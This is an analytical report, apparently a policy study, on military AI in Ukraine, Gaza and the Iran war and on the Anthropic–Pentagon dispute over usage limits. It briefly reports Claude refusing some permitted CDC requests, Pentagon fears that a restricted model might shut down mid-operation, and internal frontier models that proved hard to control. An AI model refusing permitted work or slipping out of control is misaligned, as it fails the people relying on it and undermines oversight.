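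Ukraine also still depends heavily on people. It trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, and soldiers told Steckler that a new pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective. One analyst estimated that at least 80 percent of a mission's success depends on the pilot's skill. In January 2026 the head of The Fourth Law called the state of drone swarms, in which many drones coordinate with one another, "overstated". *Views from Ukraine on Digitalised Warfare*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, concludes that Ukraine owes more of its success to connecting its systems and data than to AI.

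Ukraine is partly an adopter. Chinese companies make many of the parts in its drones, and American weapons had automatic target recognition and terminal guidance decades ago. Ukrainian companies developed their own cheap versions of these technologies and improved them in combat. Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve a new unmanned system, but it can now do so in as little as two weeks. A soldier told Steckler that if new equipment failed at the front, his unit would simply stop using it.

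Even in Ukraine's military, senior commanders at first resisted first-person-view drones and fibre-optic ones, which looked crude to them. Russia gained an early advantage before demand from the front overcame the commanders' doubts.

Neither Russia nor Ukraine has kept a lead for long. Both put Nvidia processors into their drones, although Russia has to get its supply through grey-market dealers. Russia has also built tens of thousands of drones from Iranian designs. In November 2026, RUSI's *Russia's New Cruise Missiles and the Rapid Iteration Trap* reported that Russia's small jet-powered missiles had outpaced Ukraine's cheap interceptor drones. It argues that a country can respond quickly only if it has spent years building its own engineering skills, an explanation that favours developers.

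Ukraine has gained from drones, which helped it hold off a much larger army when it was short of soldiers and artillery shells. AI made some of those drones considerably better, but most of the gain came from skilled pilots, quick learning and the large number of drones.

### Israel in Gaza

Israel used AI in Gaza mainly to recommend targets. In April 2024, Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine +972 about a system called Lavender, which searched surveillance data for people who resembled known militants. They said it had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians, that about 10 percent of its judgements were wrong, and that an officer might spend only 20 seconds checking a name before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its systems only helped analysts, who had to examine each target independently.

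A second system, the Gospel, recommended buildings to attack. These tools probably removed a limit on the bombing, because Israeli analysts had struggled to find new targets as fast as aircraft could strike them. Israel's military intelligence built much of the software, so Israel was both developer and adopter.

It's hard to say how much strategic advantage Israel gained from AI. By the ceasefire of October 2025, it had killed most of Hamas's senior leaders, and Gaza's health ministry had reported more than 67,000 deaths. Hamas still controlled part of the territory. Israel also had complete control of the air and could have bombed Gaza heavily without AI, as it had in earlier wars.

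### American language models in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and the fighting lasted until 8 April. Scharre thinks this war probably saw the first significant use of large language models on the battlefield. American planners used Claude through the Maven Smart System to rank targets and plan which aircraft and weapons should attack together. This was useful because commanders often redirected aircraft to new targets mid-flight.

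Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Claude to produce and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They say this was more than twice the pace of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Steckler repeats figures from an official at the agency that analyses American satellite imagery: staff once processed fewer than 100 targets a day, computer vision (AI that recognises objects in images) raised that to 1,000, and adding Claude raised it to 5,000.

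These figures measure how fast staff could work, and the campaign needed much less than that. American forces struck about 13,000 targets in 38 days:

13,000 ÷ 38 ≈ 340 targets a day

At 5,000 a day, staff could have processed that many targets in less than three days. On most days, the limit was probably the supply of aircraft, weapons and worthwhile targets, so processing fifty times as many targets did not increase military power fiftyfold. Faster planning may still have mattered on the first day, when surprise was greatest, and against targets that moved.

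The figures also don't measure whether the targets were the right ones. The US military is formally investigating an airstrike on a school in the town of Minab that killed more than 175 children and teachers. Steckler mentions the strike when discussing human oversight, but does not say that AI selected the target.

A commentary from Stanford University's Hoover Institution credits American airpower with significantly degrading Iran's arsenal and stresses the large role of aircraft carriers, air bases and ordinary planes. The United States had most of these long before Claude existed. AI probably made the bombing faster, but nobody has published an estimate of how much less damage the same aircraft would have done without it.

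### Iran's reply with cheap weapons

Iran launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region. Scharre reports in Foreign Affairs that the attacks killed seven American service members and destroyed or damaged at least eight US aircraft. One was an E-3 Sentry, a $300 million radar plane, and the United States has only 15 left. In The i Paper's *Trump is hailing his military success* (2026), the air-power analyst Christoph Bergs describes a deliberate pattern of attacks on radars, communications and aircraft.

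Most of these weapons did not need AI. Iran's best-known drone, the Shahed, normally flies to coordinates that its crew enters before launch. A drone can follow a fixed route without software that learns from data, although Horowitz and Kahn, in *The New Era of Drone Warfare Takes Root in Iran*, describe the weapons of precise mass as increasingly autonomous.

Iran gained an advantage from the low price of its drones. A Shahed drone costs about $35,000, or as little as $7,000 by some recent estimates, while a Patriot missile that can shoot it down costs about $4 million. American forces used up about half of their Patriot stock during the war. They also used at least half, and perhaps as much as 80 percent, of the interceptors for THAAD, another missile defence system. The United States will need years to replace them.

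Defenders can use AI to reduce this disadvantage. Merops, an AI-powered system for shooting down drones, uses interceptors that cost about $15,000 each, so the price of one Patriot would buy more than 260 of them. But the United States does not yet make enough of these interceptors, and they cannot replace Patriots against ballistic missiles.

The United States also copied the Shahed. In the summer of 2025 SpektreWorks, a small American company, won a $30 million contract for LUCAS, a drone it reverse-engineered from the Iranian design. American forces were using LUCAS in combat less than a year later. In this case Iran was the developer, and Russia and the United States were adopters. This is one of the clearest recent examples of a major power adopting a weaker country's weapon, but we can learn little about AI from it.

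When Scharre wrote in June 2026, the Iranian government was still in power and still tightly controlled the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. He concluded that the United States had not achieved its objectives. Iran had suffered heavy losses, including much of its arsenal. The United States had developed the most advanced AI in the war and was the first to use it on a large scale. The AI gave it speed, but did not produce the political outcome it wanted.

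### Does it matter more to adopt first?

Scharre argues that which armed force first adopts an AI tool matters more than which country first develops it, because AI spreads faster than armed forces can fit it into their work. He expects that within months China's military will have models as capable as those used against Iran.

He still thinks developers have some influence, and he wants the United States to keep restricting China's access to chips. He also points out that AI companies can delay the spread of a capability by not releasing it publicly. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated in April 2026 that the best cyber capabilities of the time would be widely available in 12 to 18 months. If companies could stretch a three-month lead to 18 months, and the Pentagon waited only one month for each model, American forces could be the only ones using a capability effectively for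 17 months, assuming both sides learn equally fast.

The war with Iran supports only part of Scharre's argument. It shows that an armed force can put a commercial model to use quickly when it already has a system to connect it to. The Pentagon had been developing Maven since 2017, so its rapid success with Claude came after about nine years of work on data, software and training. But adopting first did not bring strategic success. Scharre could reasonably reply that AI cannot rescue a war with unrealistic aims, and that the United States might have done worse without it.

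Some analysts doubt his wider claim that new technology is eroding American superiority. Dennis Blair, a retired admiral who once commanded US forces in the Pacific, argues that China cannot conquer Taiwan and that trends in military technology now favour Taiwan and the United States, according to Semafor's *China's limited defense capacity*. According to Domino Theory, a news site that covers Taiwan, Blair wrote that China was "consistently thwarted" when the Pentagon simulated an invasion using both sides' secret weapons. He thinks some public war games ended in Chinese victories because they gave too much weight to China's missiles and left out ways to counter them.

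Because the simulations took place over the past decade, many must have been run before armed forces could use language models for planning. They are therefore better evidence about ships, missiles and geography than about AI. Outsiders also cannot check them.

Shugart, a retired submarine officer, thinks Blair underestimates China. Blair compared China's maritime power to that of France, Japan or the United Kingdom, but Shugart counts more than twice as many Chinese combat ships as those three navies have combined. He also doubts that Taiwan can copy Ukraine's use of drones. Taiwan's president has proposed building about 200,000 over five years, which is roughly what Ukraine planned to build every ten days in 2026. China could also cut off the imported parts that Taiwan would need to build more.

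Bronk (2025) argues in *America's Drone Delusion*, published by Foreign Affairs, that the lessons of Ukraine do not apply to a conflict with China. He explains that short-range drones have worked so well in Ukraine because neither side controls the air and neither has been able to manoeuvre on a large scale since mid-2023. Small units attack slowly across minefields towards fixed defences, which gives quadcopters plenty of targets. In a war over Taiwan, much of the fighting would take place over hundreds of miles of sea, where most quadcopters would be useless unless carried close to the enemy.

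The war with Iran, which began after Bronk wrote, partly supports his argument. The side that controlled the air did far more damage, but long-range drones and missiles still hit its bases, so his argument is stronger for quadcopters than for weapons like the Shahed. It also fits poorly with Blair's, since Blair expects drones to help save Taiwan.

RUSI's *The Next China Shock Will Hit Defence* reaches the opposite conclusion from Blair's. Its author, who has worked at Google and Airbus, argues that if machines do most of the fighting in future wars, whoever can combine AI with robots and build them by the million will win. He thinks China is in the best position to do so. His argument assumes a large change in how wars are fought, because people still fly most of the drones in Ukraine.

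### Eight obstacles to using AI in the US armed forces

Steckler uses the example of autonomous drones to explain why the US armed forces struggle to adopt AI. He sorts the obstacles into eight groups: technology, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration into units, and human oversight.

Technical problems have limited what militaries gain from AI. A small drone cannot carry a large computer or battery, and the best object-detection models that run on small onboard processors perform about 30 percent worse than the laboratory versions. Developers also lack data. The driverless-taxi company Waymo has more than 500,000 hours of recordings from the places where its cars drive, and it still uses remote staff to help with difficult situations. Nobody has that much data from battlefields, where the enemy will also try to deceive the software. US Marines once got past an AI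 surveillance camera by disguising themselves as trees or moving under cardboard boxes. One of the US Navy's technology officers said that it captured only a tiny percentage of the data it could collect from its own ships.

**Culture.** In Iraq in 2006, the US Army paired Apache attack helicopters with drones. The brigade commander said this raised mission success from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent. But the Army then treated drones mainly as helpers for helicopter pilots. From 2014 it paired Apaches with the Shadow, an ageing surveillance drone that took a long time to launch and could not fly in some weather that the Apache could handle. Some units left their Shadows behind when they deployed. The Army still kept the programme until 2025 and spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it. In 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for the squadron's commitment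 to the pairing.

The Army showed two opposite faults in the Apache case. It was slow to change how it fought, and once it had chosen a change, it was slow to admit that the change wasn't working. Kuo found the second fault in the British army's tank exercises.

Each service also adopts the drones that fit its identity. Scharre notes that the Air Force resisted automatic take-off and landing because it thought of drone operators as pilots, while the Army accepted both early. But the Army insisted on sending its operators to the war zone, so at any given time about two-thirds of them were at home between deployments and not flying. The Air Force flew its drones from bases in the United States, so it could keep its crews working. The Navy turned a planned carrier-based combat drone into a refuelling plane, which Scharre thinks it did to protect pilots' jobs.

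**Bureaucracy.** In 2023 the Pentagon launched the Replicator Initiative to deliver thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. By the deadline in August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds. Most were Switchblades, which cost roughly $100,000 each, whereas most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000. Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that procedures had held it back. It had no budget of its own, so it had to spend the military services' money through their existing contracts. One office managed the Switchblade's airframe and another its warhead.

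Politics can also hold militaries back. For more than a decade the Air Force has wanted to retire the Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, and spend the money on one better suited to electronic warfare, but Congress has repeatedly stopped it. Members of both parties also fought for years to keep building the Littoral Combat Ship, a troubled class of small warship, because the programme supported thousands of jobs. Companies' employees can be an obstacle too, as in 2018, when protests at Google led it to leave Project Maven.

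**Industry.** Chinese companies make about 90 percent of the commercial drones sold in the United States. One manufacturer said building drones in the United States was 100 times more expensive because American rules limit Chinese parts in weapons. Labour costs add to the difference. A Ukrainian drone company told Steckler it paid its average worker $500 a month, while a comparable American worker earns more than $5,000. In the first phase of a Pentagon drone competition with more than $1 billion in contracts at stake, a Ukrainian company working with a British partner beat every American entrant.

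The Pentagon now plans to produce 340,000 cheap drones by 2027. At its planned 2026 rate, Ukraine would produce that many in less than three weeks. The LUCAS drone is a more hopeful example, since a company with perhaps 15 employees took it from contract to combat within a year.

**Testing.** The Navy ordered the Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, in 2012, and it first flew in 2013. The Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019, and in 2024 decided to get rid of it. That pace would be far too slow for AI, but skipping tests also causes problems. The Switchblade had not been tested enough against jamming, and it performed poorly in Ukraine. In May 2025, the Pentagon ordered cuts of nearly 74 percent to its testing office's staff and 80 percent to the office's budget.

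Integrating drones into units requires training crews, supplying batteries, keeping the drones away from friendly aircraft and deciding which unit should own them. Infantry brigades valued the Shadow drone for surveillance, but a former operator said aviation units saw it as "just a liability". Replicator gave units new systems without new doctrine. In 2024, when the Navy was fighting the Houthis off Yemen, the captain of one warship made what may well have been the right decision to postpone an AI software update because he did not know how well it would work in combat.

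**Human oversight.** American commanders have to approve most attacks, which causes a delay that AI cannot remove without removing the commander's judgement. Pilots told Steckler that they waited about five minutes for permission in Iraq in the early 2000s, but up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. Rules of engagement could therefore make the same technology useful in one war and too slow in another.

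Steckler would keep some of these obstacles, including rigorous tests for complex weapons and clear human responsibility for the use of force. He would move faster with cheap drones that soldiers can try out and abandon. He also considers what would change in a total war with a country like China, and how much the obstacles affect AI that runs only on computers.

| Obstacle | In a total war | For AI software |
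|---|---|---|
| Technical | More money and talent would help, but the hardest problems might remain | Language models still make mistakes that matter in high-stakes decisions |
| Cultural | Officers would cling to familiar methods at first, then change | Acceptance is higher for analysis than for decisions |
| Bureaucratic | Much faster | Slow institutions still delay adoption |
| Political | Among the first to disappear | Local opposition can delay data centres |
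| Industrial | Output would rise, but shortages of batteries, chips and rare earths would remain | No drone factories, but a lot of computing power |
| Testing | Faster, with a minimum standard of safety | Cheaper, though realistic tests are hard to design |
| Integration | Still complex, however urgent the war | Varies with the task and the unit |
| Human oversight | Might loosen in a much larger and faster war | Lighter where the software does not control weapons |

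The right-hand column helps explain why the United States did well with Maven and badly with Replicator. Maven runs in a fairly small number of headquarters, which already had computers, data connections and trained staff. A drone programme depends on factories, supply depots and hundreds of units. Success with planning software is therefore a poor guide to how quickly the United States could field autonomous weapons.

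Drones are also a hard test, as Steckler acknowledges, because autonomous ones combine nearly all of the difficulties. Several of his examples, including the Shadow and the Global Hawk, involve little modern AI. They are good evidence of how the Pentagon handles new equipment, but it may be quicker to adopt a program that staff can open on a computer they already have.

### The Pentagon's attempt to speed up

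The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 is mainly aimed at the bureaucratic obstacle. Besides setting the 30-day target for new models, it created a board that meets monthly and can waive any internal rule that Congress has not written into law. Officials who refuse a data request must justify the refusal within seven days. After a dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude, the Pentagon also let eight companies, up from one, supply leading AI models to its most secret networks.

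The Pentagon's use of language models has grown quickly. About three million military and civilian staff now have access to them, and the Pentagon says that more than one million have used them. That is about a third, which is impressive for such a large organisation, but the figure treats a clerk who tried a chatbot once the same as a planner who uses one all day. Scharre suggests that the Pentagon should also track how many people are active each month and how much computing power it has and uses. He also wants detailed studies of whether AI makes work faster, cheaper and more accurate, which would be more informative than any count of users.

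The strategy has been less successful at showing results. It set a July 2026 deadline for first demonstrations of its main AI projects. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the Pentagon had missed it and said nothing about the projects' status. They agree that many of the old rules had to go, but argue that the Pentagon lacks the staff and testing capacity to use AI widely. A presidential memorandum in June called for reliable, controllable AI but also required the Pentagon to deploy new models within a month. It did not specify which office should check the models' reliability, and it provided no money for the work.

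Hurried testing could even slow adoption. A language model can present a wrong target with precise coordinates and a confident explanation, so tired staff may accept it too readily. If staff discover such errors themselves, they may stop trusting the system and work around it. Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark called HalluLens, on which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. The benchmark dates from 2025 and tests chatbots answering trivia from memory, whereas Maven gives its users real intelligence data. But the wide range is a good reason to test each model on the work it will do.

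American officials report mixed results from military AI. *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes Paul Damchik, an adviser on Army intelligence technology, as saying that automated target recognition has "really earned its place". It does work that once took analysts days or months. He thinks companies have repeatedly overpromised on automated intelligence analysis, which he says "doesn't exist today". AI can help analysts search and question data, but he believes people still have to judge what the data means. An Air Force official on the same panel said AI had been most useful for taking over routine work, including in personnel and logistics.

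These are two officials' impressions, but they fit what happened in Iran. The software did best at finding and sorting things, while the war's main difficulties were deciding what to attack and judging what an attack would achieve.

### Do Chinese forces face the same problems?

China has some of the advantages that the United States lacks. It is by far the largest maker of drones, and it can use its own cheap parts. Steckler cites reports that Chinese soldiers also train to fight enemies who use AI, by corrupting their data, exploiting weaknesses in their algorithms and attacking their data centres. Culver, Czin and Hass (2026) write in *Is China’s military as strong as it looks?* that China's military has changed dramatically this century into a technologically advanced and highly lethal force.

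But China seems to share some problems with other militaries. *Lessons-learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), from the Institute for the Study of War in Washington, argues that China's military has already invested so much in AI-enabled swarms and large reconnaissance drones that it probably misreads recent wars. According to the paper, China's military expects future wars to suit the weapons it has chosen. The US Army made a similar mistake with the Apache and the Shadow, and swarms have so far disappointed in Ukraine.

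Political control is a more distinctive problem. In January 2026 China removed Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman of the commission that commands its armed forces, and Liu Zhenli, the head of its joint staff. *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (2026) predicts that these removals and the continuing purge of generals will have an immense effect. Officers who fear investigation have little reason to report that a favoured project has failed, and an armed force learning to use something new needs such reports most. It is too early to tell whether the purges will discourage this reporting or help modernisation by removing corrupt officers who were holding it back.

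Horowitz suspects that authoritarian governments will have a stronger incentive to use AI to remove people from military decisions, because they trust their own people less. That could make China quicker to adopt autonomous weapons. It could also leave Chinese forces with fewer people who can notice when the software is wrong, as Ukrainian pilots do every day.

The comparison with the United States is lopsided because much more of the American record is public. We know about Replicator's missed target and the Apache programme because officials, soldiers and journalists could discuss them. China publishes no comparable usage figures, and *The PLA’s Long March toward a World-Class Military* (Frohman, 2025) treats how well China gets new technology from its economy to its armed forces as a question that still needs research. A shortage of reported failures should not count as evidence that China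 adopts AI well. Chinese forces have also not fought a major war since 1979, so they have had no test comparable to the American use of Maven in Iran.

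## Can the companies that build the models decide who benefits?

In this section, developers are companies and adopters are states. Armed forces get their most capable AI from companies, which can attach conditions to a model or refuse to supply it. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to hold the US Department of Defense to two conditions. The resulting dispute is the best test so far of how much power a supplier has.

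### What Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute in detail, based partly on the two sides' emails. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Until early 2026, Claude was the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

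Anthropic's terms for the military had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it disagreed.

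Pentagon officials thought a supplier should not set such limits. Hegseth said that Raytheon does not tell the armed forces how to use its missiles, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a New York Times report in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

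Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and the court found no evidence that the company wanted a say in operations beyond its usage policy. Still, if Michael's account of the December meeting is accurate, his concern was reasonable, because a commander cannot wait to reach a company by phone during an attack.

### How the government responded

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and gave him three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If he refused, the Pentagon would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, it might treat the company as indispensable rather than dangerous, and use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic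 provide Claude without restrictions.

Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

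OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours. eWeek's *Anthropic Blacklisted, OpenAI Welcomed* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the deal contained the same two limits and a third, on AI-powered social credit systems. Government officials said OpenAI had agreed to all lawful purposes. The Pentagon either accepted limits from OpenAI that it had punished Anthropic for requesting, as Altman's account implies, or avoided those limits by changing suppliers, as the officials' account implies.

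Talks with Anthropic continued anyway. On 4 March, the day the company received formal notice that it was a supply chain risk, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The email makes it hard to believe that he saw the company as a saboteur.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In August the District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it in public. Michael replied that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting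 of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that an over-restricted model might shut down and cause an operation to fail.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, since it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

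The lawsuits are about how severely the government may punish a company that says no, so a final victory would not give Anthropic the power to impose its limits. Even the California court said that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier.

### The Air Force's order to contractors

Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports that the deadline for removing Anthropic's products moved twice, from 27 August, six months after Hegseth's announcement, to 2 September and then to 29 September. In the memo that set the last date, the Pentagon no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk", probably because the California court had suspended that designation a week earlier.

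On 9 July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to find every Anthropic product in their systems, report them by 1 August and remove them by 1 September. Finding them all was difficult because software companies build on one another's products, so a contractor may not know that a program it bought relies on Claude.

About a month later the Air Force told contractors to "stand by", which meant they did not have to remove anything for the time being. It warned that the guidance could change again depending on the lawsuits. A Pentagon official told the New York Times that the pause was temporary and the order to remove Anthropic's products was absolute. The newspaper attributed the pause to Hegseth wanting to punish Anthropic without weakening the armed forces, since the company's software was deeply embedded in the defence industry.

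The Pentagon replaced Claude much faster in its own classified systems. In September, Michael said that about 90 percent of this work had moved to other models and that Palantir's Maven system had switched months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Officials had told the New York Times in August that the figure was close to 100 percent, so neither number is exact. By either figure, the Pentagon replaced most of its main supplier's work in less than seven months.

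### What can a company control once it has delivered a model?

A company can enforce its terms of use only if it can tell when a customer breaks them. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. The government version has a monitor that scores requests for risk, but it cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Anthropic also cannot read the Pentagon's requests, alter a model after delivering it or shut it down. Its two limits were therefore promises in a contract that it had no technical means to enforce. They still mattered, because a government that openly broke them might face lawsuits or leaks.

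These contracts matter more because there is little legislation on the subject. Contracts, rather than laws or regulations, increasingly set the rules for military AI, according to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026).

Training gives a company more direct control, because a model trained to refuse certain requests will refuse them on any network. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency to solve the problem. Michael feared that Anthropic might secretly train its moral views into a military model. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it, which should catch common refusals but could miss rare ones.

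A company can also withhold its next model, leaving an armed force with an old one while the leading models improve. At the pace Mozilla estimated, after six months the newest models can handle tasks about twice as long as the old one can. This puts the force at a real disadvantage, though only a small one if it can get similar models elsewhere.

### Who received Mythos early?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company judged it too dangerous for general release and offered it to selected organisations for defensive work under a programme called Project Glasswing. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that around 40 organisations had access but that Anthropic had named only 12. One unnamed recipient was the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon agency that spies on foreign communications. British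 intelligence had access through the UK's AI Security Institute.

A Pentagon spy agency was using Anthropic's newest model while Pentagon lawyers argued in court that the company was a threat. The White House was also negotiating wider government access, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026).

Most recipients used Mythos to search their own systems for weaknesses, but how much this helped is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. If a company uses Mythos to fix a widely used program, anyone who installs the update is safer, including people outside the group and in rival countries.

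Offensive work helps only the country that does it. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that by August the NSA was using Mythos to test the US military's defences and to look for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A recently departed official said that shutting this work down would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament". The government described the NSA's use as experimental, and nobody has said publicly whether the agency broke into anything it could not have entered before.

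The head start was also short. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public on 9 June, but safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model and the full capability remained restricted. Given their lag in cyber skills, open-weight models would by October roughly match the closed models of March or April, though Mythos may have been far enough ahead of its contemporaries to keep its lead for longer.

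Restricted access can fail in simpler ways. Unauthorised users got into Mythos through a contractor, according to the OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents. Approving 40 organisations can give many thousands of people access, and each supplier those organisations use adds more.

Anthropic has since made vetted access a regular part of its business. In November it released one underlying model in two forms, according to its announcement. Anyone can buy Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, so the company decides which defenders get the more useful version.

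The US government has shown it can overrule such choices. In June it barred foreign citizens from using Anthropic's model. The ban applied even to some of the engineers who had developed the model, and the government lifted it two weeks later without explanation. In August it told the leading American companies that it would review new models before release. The review exempts open models, so it does not cover many Chinese models.

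### Models that companies keep for themselves

A company can also decide not to release a model. In November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had proved hard to control in internal tests (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Staff were debating whether to keep future models internal. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

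A company that keeps a model internal can use it to write software, find flaws in its own systems or do research, while its customers have no access to it. The company cannot use the model to plan an air campaign, because it has no aircraft, intelligence data or legal authority to fight. To turn the model into military power, it would need to work with a state, which would then learn what the model could do and might demand it.

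Companies' internal use of unreleased models could still change which states benefit. A company that shares such a model only with its own government gives that government a lead that comparisons of public models would not reveal. If the company shares it with nobody, the model gives its country's armed forces no advantage over a rival's, and they fall behind if the rival's companies are less cautious.

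### How strong is a supplier's power?

The Pentagon removed Claude from most of its systems because OpenAI, Google and xAI could supply models for the same planning and analysis. It kept Mythos, which the same company made, because senior NSA officials argued that finding and fixing flaws in military systems would be far harder without it. A supplier's power appears to depend on how much better its model is than the best alternative for a particular task.

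Switching time matters too. In an invented example, a model is worth 10 a month to an armed force and the next-best supplier's model is worth 8. The force needs six months to switch, and the second supplier catches up after ten. If the first company can turn its model off immediately, the force loses:

6 × 10 + 4 × 2 = 68

If the force can keep using the old model until the replacement is ready, it loses only:

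4 × 2 = 8

The Pentagon's position was close to the second case because Anthropic could not shut down the models it had delivered. Armed forces that use a model on a company's servers are closer to the first case.

Michael said the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on one model. According to the site Live in the Future, eight companies can now supply the Pentagon's most secret networks: Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection AI, SpaceX and Oracle. But Oracle mainly provides computing and Nvidia is best known for chips, so the Pentagon has fewer than eight alternatives if it wants a leading model.

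The Pentagon can at least get new models quickly from these suppliers. One official said it had added a version of Gemini within four days of the model's commercial release. Michael also said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than both. He is a party to the dispute, and the comparison may be unfair if users were judging new OpenAI models against a version of Claude from before the ban.

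Another official told Vincent that he could do four hours of work on government systems in 20 minutes at home with Claude. This is weak evidence that the Pentagon needed Claude. The official blamed GenAI.mil, which did not let him build AI agents or connect a model to his email, and changing the supplier would not remove those limits.

States can also compel a company to cooperate. The US government never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act, so nobody knows how far the law would reach. Making a company hand over an existing model would probably be easier than making unwilling engineers train a new one well. Only governments with power over a company can compel it. Washington could threaten Anthropic in ways that a small ally buying the same model could not.

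Very few states can realistically build a leading model. Each of the four largest American investors in AI planned to spend more on it in 2026 than all but a few countries spend on defence. Much of that money pays for serving customers, so a government could spend less, but it would still need chips and scarce researchers. More specialised systems, such as Israel's targeting software, are easier to build. A state that cannot train a large model can run an open-weight one, which is a few months behind the leading models and which no company can switch off.

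An opinion article in Fortune (2026) argues that a few private firms hold "effective veto power" over how the United States uses AI. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests that their power is weaker. Anthropic could refuse to sign a contract, but it could not stop the Pentagon from seeking the same uses from its competitors. A veto would require all the leading companies to refuse together. More than 300 Google employees and 60 OpenAI employees urged their companies to keep the same limits as Anthropic, but OpenAI made its deal with the Pentagon anyway.

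### Profit, bargaining power and military advantage

Anthropic's military contract was worth at most $100 million a year on average, but the company told the court that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Most of the threatened loss came from other customers, more than a hundred of which contacted the company in alarm. Anthropic had a legal interest in emphasising the harm, and some customers stayed. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that it could keep working with Anthropic outside defence, according to Fortune (2026). Even so, a government can have more bargaining power than the size of its purchases suggests, because its measures can also threaten a company's sales to other customers.

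Companies that connect models to military data may be harder to replace than the companies that make the models. The Pentagon removed Claude from Maven but kept Maven, so Palantir still supplied the system that thousands of staff had learned to use. The Brennan Center's *The Business of Military AI* reports that Palantir and the drone maker Anduril have increased their share of defence revenue faster than most comparable contractors. It also warns that industry leaders are gaining influence over how the government buys, tests and oversees products they profit from. This influence is less visible than the power to refuse publicly, and it may last longer.

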